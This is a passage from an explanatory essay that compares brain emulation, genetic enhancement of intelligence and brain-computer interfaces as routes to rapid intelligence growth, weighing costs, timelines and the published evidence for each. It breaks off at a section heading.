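Electron microscopes can show the wiring, but a human brain would have to be cut into 30 to 40 million slices. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its size, so they can see the synapses with ordinary light microscopes. They can also stain particular proteins to identify each synapse's type, which is hard to tell from its shape alone.

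Software then traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. But the work required is falling fast. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces human checking about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, makes neurons easier to tell apart by tagging each one with a combination of proteins that gives it its own colour.

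| Wiring map | Estimated cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, Wellcome Trust estimate of 2023 | $7–21 billion | People check the tracing |
| Mouse, Schons | $100 million to a few hundred million | AI does nearly all the checking |
| First human, Schons | about $100 billion | Microscopes and storage cost what they do now |
| Human, LessWrong memo | about $4 billion | Much faster microscopes reach the necessary resolution |

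The two estimates for a human brain differ 25-fold. The memo's lower figure relies on microscopes that work 56 times as fast as those used for the best expansion scans, but don't yet resolve enough detail to trace neurons. Until a microscope has both the speed and the resolution, Schons's figure is safer for planning.

### How neurons fire and how they learn

A wiring map doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how those responses change with experience. Researchers need to know both to turn the map into a working model.

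The fast rules describe how a neuron adds up incoming signals and fires or stays silent, all within milliseconds. Biophysicists have known the equations for decades. Simplified versions reproduce the firing of real neurons where researchers can compare them with recordings, but it is unclear how much detail emulating a whole brain would require.

The slow rules cover learning. Synapses grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks new ones form and old ones disappear. Most brain models keep every connection and its strength fixed. According to the memo, an emulation like this might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could perhaps manage a short exchange, but it couldn't do research because it would have no lasting memory of what it found.

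The slow rules of learning are the larger unknown because they are hard to observe. Researchers would need to follow individual synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue and give only one image. Neurons grown in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but their conditions may be quite unlike those in a brain. Learning also depends on gene activity, hormones and sleep, which most models don't include.

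Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could matter a great deal. The memo notes that antidepressants change how people process emotion, and that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. By contrast, people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore start out as a recognisable person and drift away from the original. The drug evidence shows that small chemical changes can have large effects on a mind, but it is not clear-cut evidence about learning rules, because benzodiazepines act directly on fast signalling between neurons, and their effect on memory may follow from that.

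Researchers have made some progress towards emulating brains. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a Columbia University-led study of a part of the elephantnose fish's brain that predicts sensory signals. The researchers combined its wiring map with other data to build what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain. The model covers one circuit in the hindbrain.

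A human emulation would need learning rules for every type of neuron. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they change. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. However, the field might have to spend most of this money only once, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules.

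### What copies could do

Suppose researchers solved all this and could run an emulated chip designer who worked as well as the original. They could copy the designer at once, without waiting for a childhood or training. A thousand copies could work on better chips and more efficient emulation software, and each gain would let researchers run more copies, which would find the next gain sooner. Researchers could also edit some of the copies, test which changes improved their work and keep those, which would be one way to exceed the original person's intelligence.

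This loop requires the slow rules, since frozen copies couldn't learn from their results. It also requires a particular person's skills, but Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains and to lack any one person's memories or personality. Such an emulation might need years of teaching before it could design anything.

An emulation's speed would also be limited by how quickly thousands of chips can exchange signals. This weakens the argument in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), an announcement by the head of the startup Eon Systems, that uploaded people could keep up with AI because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step. Updating the neurons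 takes about 11 of those, leaving about 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, each step has to finish in 10 microseconds, which isn't enough time even to update the neurons. More chips would help, but at about a hundred times human speed, a single message between chips would take up the entire step.

A workforce of brain emulations running at five times human speed would do a year's work in about ten weeks. That would be very useful, but a century of research would still take about twenty years.

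Memory would also limit the gains from better software. By the memo's estimate, updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would cut the whole emulation's computation by a factor of 10 to 50, but the computer still has to store the state of every synapse, including the idle ones. Once programmers have made that saving, running more copies requires more memory chips, unless someone finds a way to shrink the model. The emulation loop would then depend on slow chip production much sooner than the AI software loop does.

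### Worms, flies, mice and people

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap to whole brain emulation in 2008, according to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a later discussion with Sandberg. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives an older forecast by Sandberg, whose median year for the technology was 2064. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

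| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete since 1986 | Crawls in a simulated body, can't learn |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | Basic model of the whole brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Predicts responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 of 440 cubic millimetres | 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
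| Human | 86 billion | About 1 of more than a million cubic millimetres | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

The worm is a difficult case for optimists because researchers have had its wiring map for forty years and still have not faithfully emulated its 300 neurons. Schons attributes this to a lack of data about what the neurons do. A crawling worm twists so much that nobody has recorded even a third of its neurons at once, and the record for a worm held still is about half. Recordings capture about 100 times as many neurons as they did 25 years ago, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, but no team has yet recorded a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal.

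Mapping is advancing faster. In September 2026, after a decade of work, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain, who work on the project at Google, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, and they say modelling one is still out of reach.

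Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, if the simulation doesn't have to match a real brain closely. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They inferred the wiring from a coarse scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

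Schons gives an optimistic forecast of a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years, and the costs could be ten times higher. The optimistic human budget is less than the $100 billion Schons gives for the wiring map alone, so it must depend on prices falling from today's levels.

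### The fly that Eon Systems announced

Eon hopes to be much quicker. On 8 March 2026 its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In a video that spread widely, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself, then eats, while a display beside it shows activity in its brain. Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy, but did not explain how Eon had measured that accuracy.

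Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The team had connected a published model of the fly's brain, made of about 140,000 simplified neurons, to a published model of its body. When a leg touches sugar in the virtual world, for example, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. It turns this activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". The body model carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new sensory input.

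However, the body model produces much of the behavior by itself. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements. Eon's fly has none of these neurons and instead uses controllers that can already make it walk and groom. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique in the newsletter Preserving Hope, points out that a simple script could replace the whole brain. If the script made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk, the video would look much the same.

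Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, her team connected a model of a worm's brain to the virtual fly's body and trained it to walk. The team trained a network to link the worm's neurons to the fly's leg muscles, while Eon chose its links partly by hand. Even with this difference, if a worm's brain can make a virtual fly walk, lifelike walking is very weak evidence that the brain model is right. Another neuroscientist, Benjamin Cowley, suggested connecting the neurons at random, as a control, to see whether the behaviour survives.

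Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also co-wrote the 2025 report, whose minimum for an emulation includes differences between types of neuron. Eon's model largely omits these differences, apart from whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. It also omits learning, hormones and most effects of hunger. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, Carboncopies calls for agreed definitions and tests of success, which would have made this dispute easier to settle.

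None of this counts against the underlying brain model, which Shiu and others published in 2024. Its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming, so a wiring map contains a lot of information about behaviour. Eon now plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Schons estimates that mapping the mouse's wiring would take about five years, not counting the time needed to work out how its neurons learn.

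### What an hour of emulation would cost

The memo's running costs are for H100-class chips, a type widely used for AI. With the extra data that learning requires, the state of all the synapses in a human brain takes up about 3.5 petabytes. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce this to 2 petabytes. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs

2,000,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 25,000 chips

which the memo's author rounds to 20,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, one emulation costs

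20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

A skilled worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation, at $40,000 an hour, is 200 times as expensive. If it runs at five times human speed, an hour's worth of work costs $8,000, still 40 times as much. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works without its weakest synapses. If it doesn't, the number of chips and the cost roughly double.

A leading AI model runs on perhaps 8 to 16 H100 chips, so the 20,000 needed for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of the model. Chip supply would also limit the number of emulations. The memo uses a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, and even all of them could run only about 2,000 emulations.

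These figures use current prices, but emulations won't arrive soon. If memory became 1.5 times cheaper each year, as computing power does, a 40-fold gap would close in about nine years and a 200-fold gap in about 13. By the late 2040s, when Schons thinks a human emulation might be possible, it could cost less to run than a person's salary. But cheaper chips would reduce the cost of AI just as much, so they wouldn't make emulations competitive with AI.

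Compression could make an emulation cheaper than a human worker much sooner. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that matching the brain's cognitive work takes about 10^15 operations a second. That is several hundred times less than the detailed brain model needs, and roughly what one H100 can do when it runs a neural network. An emulation compressed that far might cost a few dollars an hour, far less than the worker.

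The most likely method is distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger model. According to the memo, this could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at moderate cost, but it is much less certain to capture how their beliefs and memories would develop over months. To learn this, the smaller network might need examples that cover equally long periods. At five times human speed, a year of emulated experience would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million to generate. That is little compared with the cost of a scan. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a decade of experience would take two years to generate. The emulated person would also have to live through that decade, which raises moral questions discussed later.

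Carlsmith's figure also concerns the work a brain does, which a system could do without being any particular person. The more freely engineers compress an emulation, the more it becomes an ordinary AI trained on brain data, while a faithful copy keeps the brain's inefficiencies, including activity unrelated to abstract thought. The memo's conclusion that emulations will cost more than purpose-built AI therefore seems sound even if compression works well. Its claim that they would cost far more than human workers is much less certain. People might still pay extra for an emulation if they trusted it more than an AI.

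### How long after AGI

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before human emulation at the current pace of neuroscience. AGI would then speed up the remaining work. Software could trace neurons almost free of charge and choose the most informative experiments. But cells would still need time to grow, and laboratories would still have to process brain tissue. The author allows

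- 3 to 12 months to work out the rules by which neurons operate and learn;
- 2 to 4 months to scan and emulate a mouse and check the result;
- 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain.

These steps mostly have to be done in sequence, for a total of 7 to 20 months. The memo's text describes about six months as very optimistic and more than a year as realistic, but its summary gives several years.

The longer figure seems easier to defend. The schedule assumes help from superintelligent AI, which may not exist when AGI arrives. Scanning a human brain in one year would also need about 16,000 microscopes, even with the faster design, which doesn't yet resolve enough detail. Scanning it in two to four months would need 48,000 to 96,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Companies could build the factories while researchers studied neurons, but they would have to commit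 billions of dollars before anyone knew whether the method worked.

The mouse test is also too short to rule out errors that appear late. If an emulation's learning rules are slightly wrong, it might behave normally for four months and abnormally in the sixth. Running the emulated mouse faster than real time wouldn't shorten the test, because researchers would still have to wait for the living mice they compared it with. A careful team might then want to repeat the test on monkeys before scanning a person.

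Detailed simulations of synapses might speed up some of this by replacing most of the experiments on living cells, although today they cost at least a thousand times as much per measurement. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply through a process with dozens of steps, each of which can fail. Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled for decades or if governments stopped it. Otherwise, AI would do much of the work of building the first human emulation, and any acceleration it caused would be under way before anyone could run one.

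## Raising human intelligence through genetics

Genetic enhancement avoids the hardest problem in brain emulation, since parents can have a child without knowing how neurons learn. Companies already sell a weak form of it, embryo selection. Couples who pick the best of five or ten embryos can expect a gain of perhaps 4 to 7 IQ points, and laboratory methods that nobody has yet made to work in humans might add several times as much. But children would still have to grow up before each new round of the feedback loop could begin.

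### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists look for them by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score uses their findings to predict one person's test result. It adds up the variants the person carries, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with higher or lower results. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that explained about 4% of the variation in intelligence. The best score now explains about 16%, a correlation of 0.4 between score and test result (0.4² = 0.16).

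Embryo selection uses such scores in in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs, lets the embryos grow for a few days and takes a few cells from each. A company reads the DNA and ranks the embryos, and the parents implant the one with the highest score. Compared with an average embryo from the same couple, the expected gain in IQ points is

selection intensity × 15 × correlation × 0.71

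Selection intensity is how far the best of a group stands above the group's average, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). For the best of ten it is 1.54. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The last factor is there because embryos from one couple differ less than unrelated people do. Their scores have half the variance found in the population, and so √½, or 0.71, of its standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.4, the best of ten embryos gains

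1.54 × 15 × 0.4 × 0.71 ≈ 6.5 points

A typical IVF cycle yields only about five usable embryos, which reduces the gain to 4.9 points. Twenty embryos would raise it to 7.9. The top embryo may also fail to implant, and parents who select for several traits will get a smaller gain in each.

These are averages, and individual children vary widely. Karavani and colleagues worked through a similar case, with ten embryos, average parents and a score that explains 15% of the variation. The selected child's expected IQ was about 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. The range with selection assumes that the score and the parents' IQs together capture all genetic influence, and it still leaves about a one-in-four chance that the child is below average. The team also checked height predictions in 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Carmi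 Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the highest height score was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

### Checking one company's claims

Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus all sell polygenic embryo selection, according to Live Science (2026). Herasight makes the strongest claims about intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight's online tool estimated a gain of 5.9 IQ points from selecting among five embryos, later revised to 5.3, and up to 9 points from selecting among twenty. The post was written by someone who has used Herasight's product, and it warns that it probably reflects Herasight's perspective better than its competitors'.

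Claims like these need testing on siblings, because a genetic score can predict well for the wrong reason. If a variant is more common in well-off families, it will correlate with high test results even if it has no effect on the brain. A score based on such variants would help tell families apart but would not help choose between two embryos from the same family.

Herasight tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, whose data it had not used to build the score. The correlation with test results was 0.406 across families, and the equivalent figure between siblings was 0.355, so the score kept most of its predictive power. The company's researchers then corrected for measurement error. The test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different results (the correlation between the two attempts is 0.607).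 Dividing 0.355 by the square root of 0.607 gives 0.456, an estimate of how well the score predicts ability itself.

| Embryos | Gain with a correlation of 0.4 | Gain with the sibling figure, 0.355 | Gain with the corrected figure, 0.456 | Herasight's public claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.9, later 5.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7.4 | |
| 20 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 9.0 | up to 9 |

The public claims match the study's results only after the correction. The correction is standard and makes sense here, because genes affect a child's ability, not the luck of one short test, but it depends on a good estimate of the measurement error. In a second sample, 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten took a longer set of tests. The figure was 0.363 before correction and 0.408 after. The corrected figure would mean a gain of about 5 points from choosing among five embryos.

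The Infinitesimal, a critic of the industry, arrives at nearly the same uncorrected number. Its *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a gain of 6 points from selecting among ten embryos, but as the maximum for any score built from common variants. It adds that when someone retakes an IQ test within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which uses a higher estimate of what common variants explain, puts the maximum at 9 points. So the dispute is mostly about whether a gain of this size is worth having, and how much it would increase with better measurement.

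Some of the other evidence is less favourable. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, about half of the predictive power came from differences between families. If the effect between siblings were only half as large as the 0.4 across the population, the best of ten embryos would gain 3.3 points. Herasight also doesn't disclose how it calculates its score, so outsiders can't verify the reported correlation. One of the study's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting it for that reason. The score works less well outside the European populations that supplied the data, with about two-thirds of its strength among African Americans.

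### Why medical bodies object

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics does not recommend polygenic embryo testing for clinical use, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) goes further. Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) advises clinics not to offer the test outside supervised research. ASRM's objections mostly concern disease. The scores come from adults, mainly of European descent, who grew up in a different environment than today's embryos will. Selecting for one trait can shift others. Many couples have too few embryos for a ranking to matter, and some might go through extra cycles of IVF to find a better one. As for intelligence, ASRM says that choosing traits is outside reproductive medicine and that nobody should use the test for it, but does not assess whether it would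 work.

The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) shares the view of Europe's human geneticists that the practice is unproven and unethical. It argues that the range around each prediction is too wide to make it reliable. That is a good reason for doctors not to promise couples anything, but it matters less to the question of a singularity, because errors about individuals average out over thousands of children.

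A small average gain also has a large effect at the top of the range. If a group's mean IQ rises by 6.5 points and its spread stays the same, the share above 145 rises from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 200. But few births could benefit, because only about 96,000 American babies, or 2.6% of the total, were born through IVF in 2023, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. If every one of them had been selected as the best of ten embryos, the country would have gained about 360 people with IQs above 145 that year, in addition to the roughly 5,000 expected anyway. That 7% increase would be too small to start an intelligence explosion.

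### Selection on a larger scale

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom looked at stronger forms of selection in a 2014 paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shulman had been a research fellow, announced the preprint in *New Paper* (2013). Shulman and Bostrom assumed a far better score than today's, one whose predictions for a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with about 4.2 now.

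| Selection | Gain assumed by Shulman and Bostrom | Gain with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 10.6 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 13.7 |
| Best of 10, five generations running | under 65 | |
| Best of 10, ten generations running | under 130 | |

They concluded that ordinary embryo selection would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Very large changes would require eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which can develop into other cell types. A couple could then have hundreds of embryos without hundreds of egg retrievals. In the table, however, a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain.

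Repeating the selection is much more powerful. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again. Nobody would be born until the last round, so several generations of selection could take a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up. Each round would bring together favourable variants from different embryos. The gains should shrink as the embryos become more alike.

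Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the nonprofit Berkeley Genomics Project, reviewed these and other methods in an overview on LessWrong. He calculates that repeated selection could raise an embryo's score by 10 standard deviations. With a score that explains a little over a ninth of the variation in intelligence, about a third of that would carry over to the trait itself:

10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 IQ points

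By his rough estimate, this would take a few months and cost about $100,000, once someone works out how to make cells in a dish go through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm.

The main obstacle is getting the epigenetic marks right. These are chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm need a particular pattern of them for an embryo to develop normally. Scientists don't fully understand that pattern and can't yet reliably produce it in a cell grown in the laboratory, which Benson-Tilsen considers the bottleneck for the whole approach. An error in the pattern could harm every child born by the method, however good the DNA.

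The 50-point gain is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The estimate relies on a correlation measured among unrelated people, and if only half of it held between siblings, the gain would be 25 points. It also assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up in the same way far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Height provides a little evidence for this. Karavani and colleagues mention an exceptionally tall basketball player whose height score was more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, but no one has a score 10 standard deviations above it. Side effects are also harder to rule out that far from the mean. Herasight found no sign that children with higher scores had more autistic traits, but those children were all within the normal range.

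### Editing embryos in 2026

Selection can only use variants that the parents, or the other donors, already carry. Editing could in principle add any variant, but intelligence is a poor target because each variant has so little effect. Suppose 10,000 variants had equal effects, each came in two equally common versions, and together they explained 35% of the variation in intelligence. Changing one copy of one variant would then add about an eighth of an IQ point, so a gain of 15 points would take about 120 correct edits. Fewer edits would be enough if some variants have larger effects. Geneticists would also have to know which variants cause the difference. Selection using a polygenic score doesn't require this, because a variant with no effect of its own predicts intelligence just as well if it is inherited along with one that has an effect.

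The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which can delete stretches of DNA or lose a whole chromosome. Base editing changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported using it in human embryos without the chromosome damage that the older method causes, according to Moran's *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*. The embryos were never intended for pregnancy (Gefen, *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*, 2026). The result is an advance for inherited diseases caused by one faulty letter, but it is still far from making 120 changes in one embryo.

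Small error rates add up over many edits. Undark describes a study of prime editing, a related technique, in ordinary body cells rather than embryos. Fewer than 1 in 500 edits caused an unwanted insertion or deletion. At exactly 1 in 500, an embryo with 120 edits would have a 21% chance of at least one such error. Editing can also change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, a problem called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't tell whether the rest are correct.

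Several companies are working on embryo editing, although US law effectively forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Of these, only Bootstrap Bio has made intelligence central to its pitch. Preventive, whose advisers include one of the inventors of prime editing, says it wants to find out whether the newest tools can safely correct severe genetic diseases. Manhattan Genomics had similar aims but closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" and has since started a successor, Origin Genomics.

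Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that embryo editing was three to five years from being ready for use in people. Three professional societies expect that just understanding the risks will take much more than a decade. Both estimates are for embryo editing in general. The first uses Amato has in mind are rare cases in which a couple would otherwise pass on a serious disease. Reliable editing for intelligence would presumably come later.

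### The wait for children to grow up

If the stem-cell methods worked, ten generations of selection might take only a few years, but the people doing the selecting would be no smarter at the end than at the start. A round of the feedback loop is complete only when the enhanced children are old enough to improve the method themselves. A child conceived at the start of 2027 would be 20 in late 2047 and might finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. Meanwhile, ordinary researchers would go on improving the scores and the laboratory techniques, perhaps quickly, as in any other field.

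Enhancing adults would bring gains sooner than waiting for enhanced children to grow up. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview suggested that a gain of two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, might be enough to start an intelligence explosion among people, because many more clever people would then work on raising intelligence further. Another participant replied that even an adult who became that much smarter overnight would need about ten years to master a new field. If research ability doubled every ten years, it would grow about a thousandfold in a century, compared with sixteenfold if it doubled with each 25-year generation.

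Nobody knows how to enhance adults to that degree. Editing genes in an adult brain would require getting the editing tools into billions of cells, and they would miss many of them. Many of the relevant genes are active only in childhood, and adults are past the periods when the brain learns most easily. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate is a gain of two or three standard deviations. He also discusses drugs that might reopen those periods and transplants of lab-grown neurons, but considers both much more speculative than changing embryos.

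### A limited gain could still matter

Hutter doubts that biology could support a singularity because he regards the brain's capacity as bounded. Evolution gives another reason for caution, which Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law. If a simple change could have made people smarter without any drawback, evolution would probably have made it already, so any such change is likely to have a hidden drawback. The argument is weaker against selection than against new drugs or invented genes, because selection only combines variants that healthy people already carry, and evolution may not have had time to bring them together. A drawback in our ancestors' environment, such as needing more food, may also matter little now.

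Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean. He would stop there because going further adds risk, so his plan doesn't need the loop to run away. Chance alone would produce about one such person in a trillion, so probably nobody alive is that intelligent. He hopes these people could solve problems that nobody now living can, including how to handle AI. The goal is about 105 IQ points above average, twice the gain in his own example of repeated selection. Reaching it would take more selection, a score that predicts intelligence better, or parents who were already exceptional.

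Hutter and Benson-Tilsen could both be right. A few thousand people far more able than any scientist in history might transform several fields within a working lifetime, even if their children were no smarter than they were. That would be a large one-time rise in research ability, not an intelligence explosion. It could still lead to one indirectly, as Bostrom expected, by speeding up work on AI or brain emulation.

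## Brain–computer interfaces and networks of people and machines

Adults could immediately use a better connection to computers or to one another, whereas enhanced children would first have to grow up. Brain implants already let some paralysed people type or speak at useful speeds. But none has let a healthy person communicate faster than by talking, and even a much faster connection might not make anyone think faster. Networks of people and machines can already do things that no individual can, but only the machine part has much room to grow.

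### What an implant reads and writes

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016, fitted its first implant in January 2024 to Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When he thinks about where the cursor should go, software recognises the pattern of firing neurons and moves the cursor there. The implant reads intended movements, which are a small part of brain activity.

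A typing implant records the brain's commands as the user tries to move their fingers, and a speech implant does the same as the user tries to talk. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a typing system in which each letter corresponds to a finger that is up, down or curled. The user attempts the movement, the software identifies the letter, and a language model corrects likely mistakes.

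An implant writes to the brain by stimulating neurons. This can produce simple sensations, but nobody knows how to add a skill this way. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles, senses and past experience, all of which differ from the pianist's. Jiang thinks stimulation could make practice more effective, but not replace it.

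### How fast the connections are

Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. English text carries only about one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. At five letters to a word,

words per minute × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ bits per second

Conversation at 150 words a minute therefore carries about 12.5 bits a second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites almost the same estimate for words, 13 bits a second, from Bergey and DeDeo. Counting the sounds of speech instead of the words gives about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

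| Method | Words a minute | Approximate bits a second | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 150 | 12.5 | |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 | |
| Ordinary typist | 50 | 4 | |
| Speech implant, UCSF (2023) | 78 | 6.5 | |
| Speech implant, Neuralink (2026) | 75 | 6 | 5.8% |
| Speech implant, Stanford (2023) | 62 | 5 | 23.8% |
| Typing implant, best participant | 22 | 2 | 1.6% |

The best speech implants are about half as fast as ordinary conversation. Their speed has hardly changed since 2023, but their accuracy has improved a great deal. Neuralink's result of 75 words a minute, announced in October, comes from one participant's first week. The company has not published a full paper or described the task, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that it is therefore unclear whether the figure was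 a peak or an average, or whether the participant chose the words.

A team at the University of California, Davis, has better evidence about daily use. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, used the team's implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months. He rated 79% of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct. In September, Paradromics (2026), another implant maker, announced that its first participant had held a phone call with her grandchildren in words she chose herself.

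Neuralink also reports cursor speeds in bits, but they aren't comparable with those for text because its test uses a grid of equally likely targets. With 1,000 targets, each correct click counts as about 10 bits, so one click a second scores 10 bits a second. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), several participants have beaten the 8 to 10 bits a second typical of able-bodied people with a mouse. The best of three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the record by orders of magnitude, but the gain since 2017 is so far roughly threefold.

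Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher figure for the company's implant, over 200 bits a second. That figure comes from a preclinical test of how much information the device can carry. It doesn't show that a person could decide what to send at anything like that rate.

### From restoring abilities to adding them

All of these users had lost abilities that most people have. An implant that works as well as a mouse changes the life of someone who can't move their hands, but it gives a healthy person no reason to have brain surgery. To enhance a healthy person, an implant would have to do something better than voice, hands and eyes can, and none has been shown to do so yet.

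Merge Labs, a research company whose co-founders include Sam Altman, wants to connect brains to computers without putting electrodes into brain tissue. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, it has raised $252 million to develop a method in which proteins would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. The first device might sit just outside the brain's protective membrane. Merge has not announced any results in people or said how it would deliver the proteins, and no existing gene therapy could spread them widely enough through an adult brain.

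Ultrasound can reach far more of the brain than electrodes can, but on its own it is slow. It detects changes in blood volume, which occur one to two seconds after neurons fire (Zhang, 2026, *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*). Merge's proteins might avoid this delay if they respond to neurons directly. Systems that use ultrasound to both read and stimulate the brain are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

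Sumner Norman, one of Merge's founders, sees restoration and enhancement as a continuum, in which devices that restore lost functions will eventually add new ones. That is plausible for the hardware, but a medical implant works by bypassing a damaged nerve or muscle, and a healthy person has no such damage.

### Whether the connection is the bottleneck

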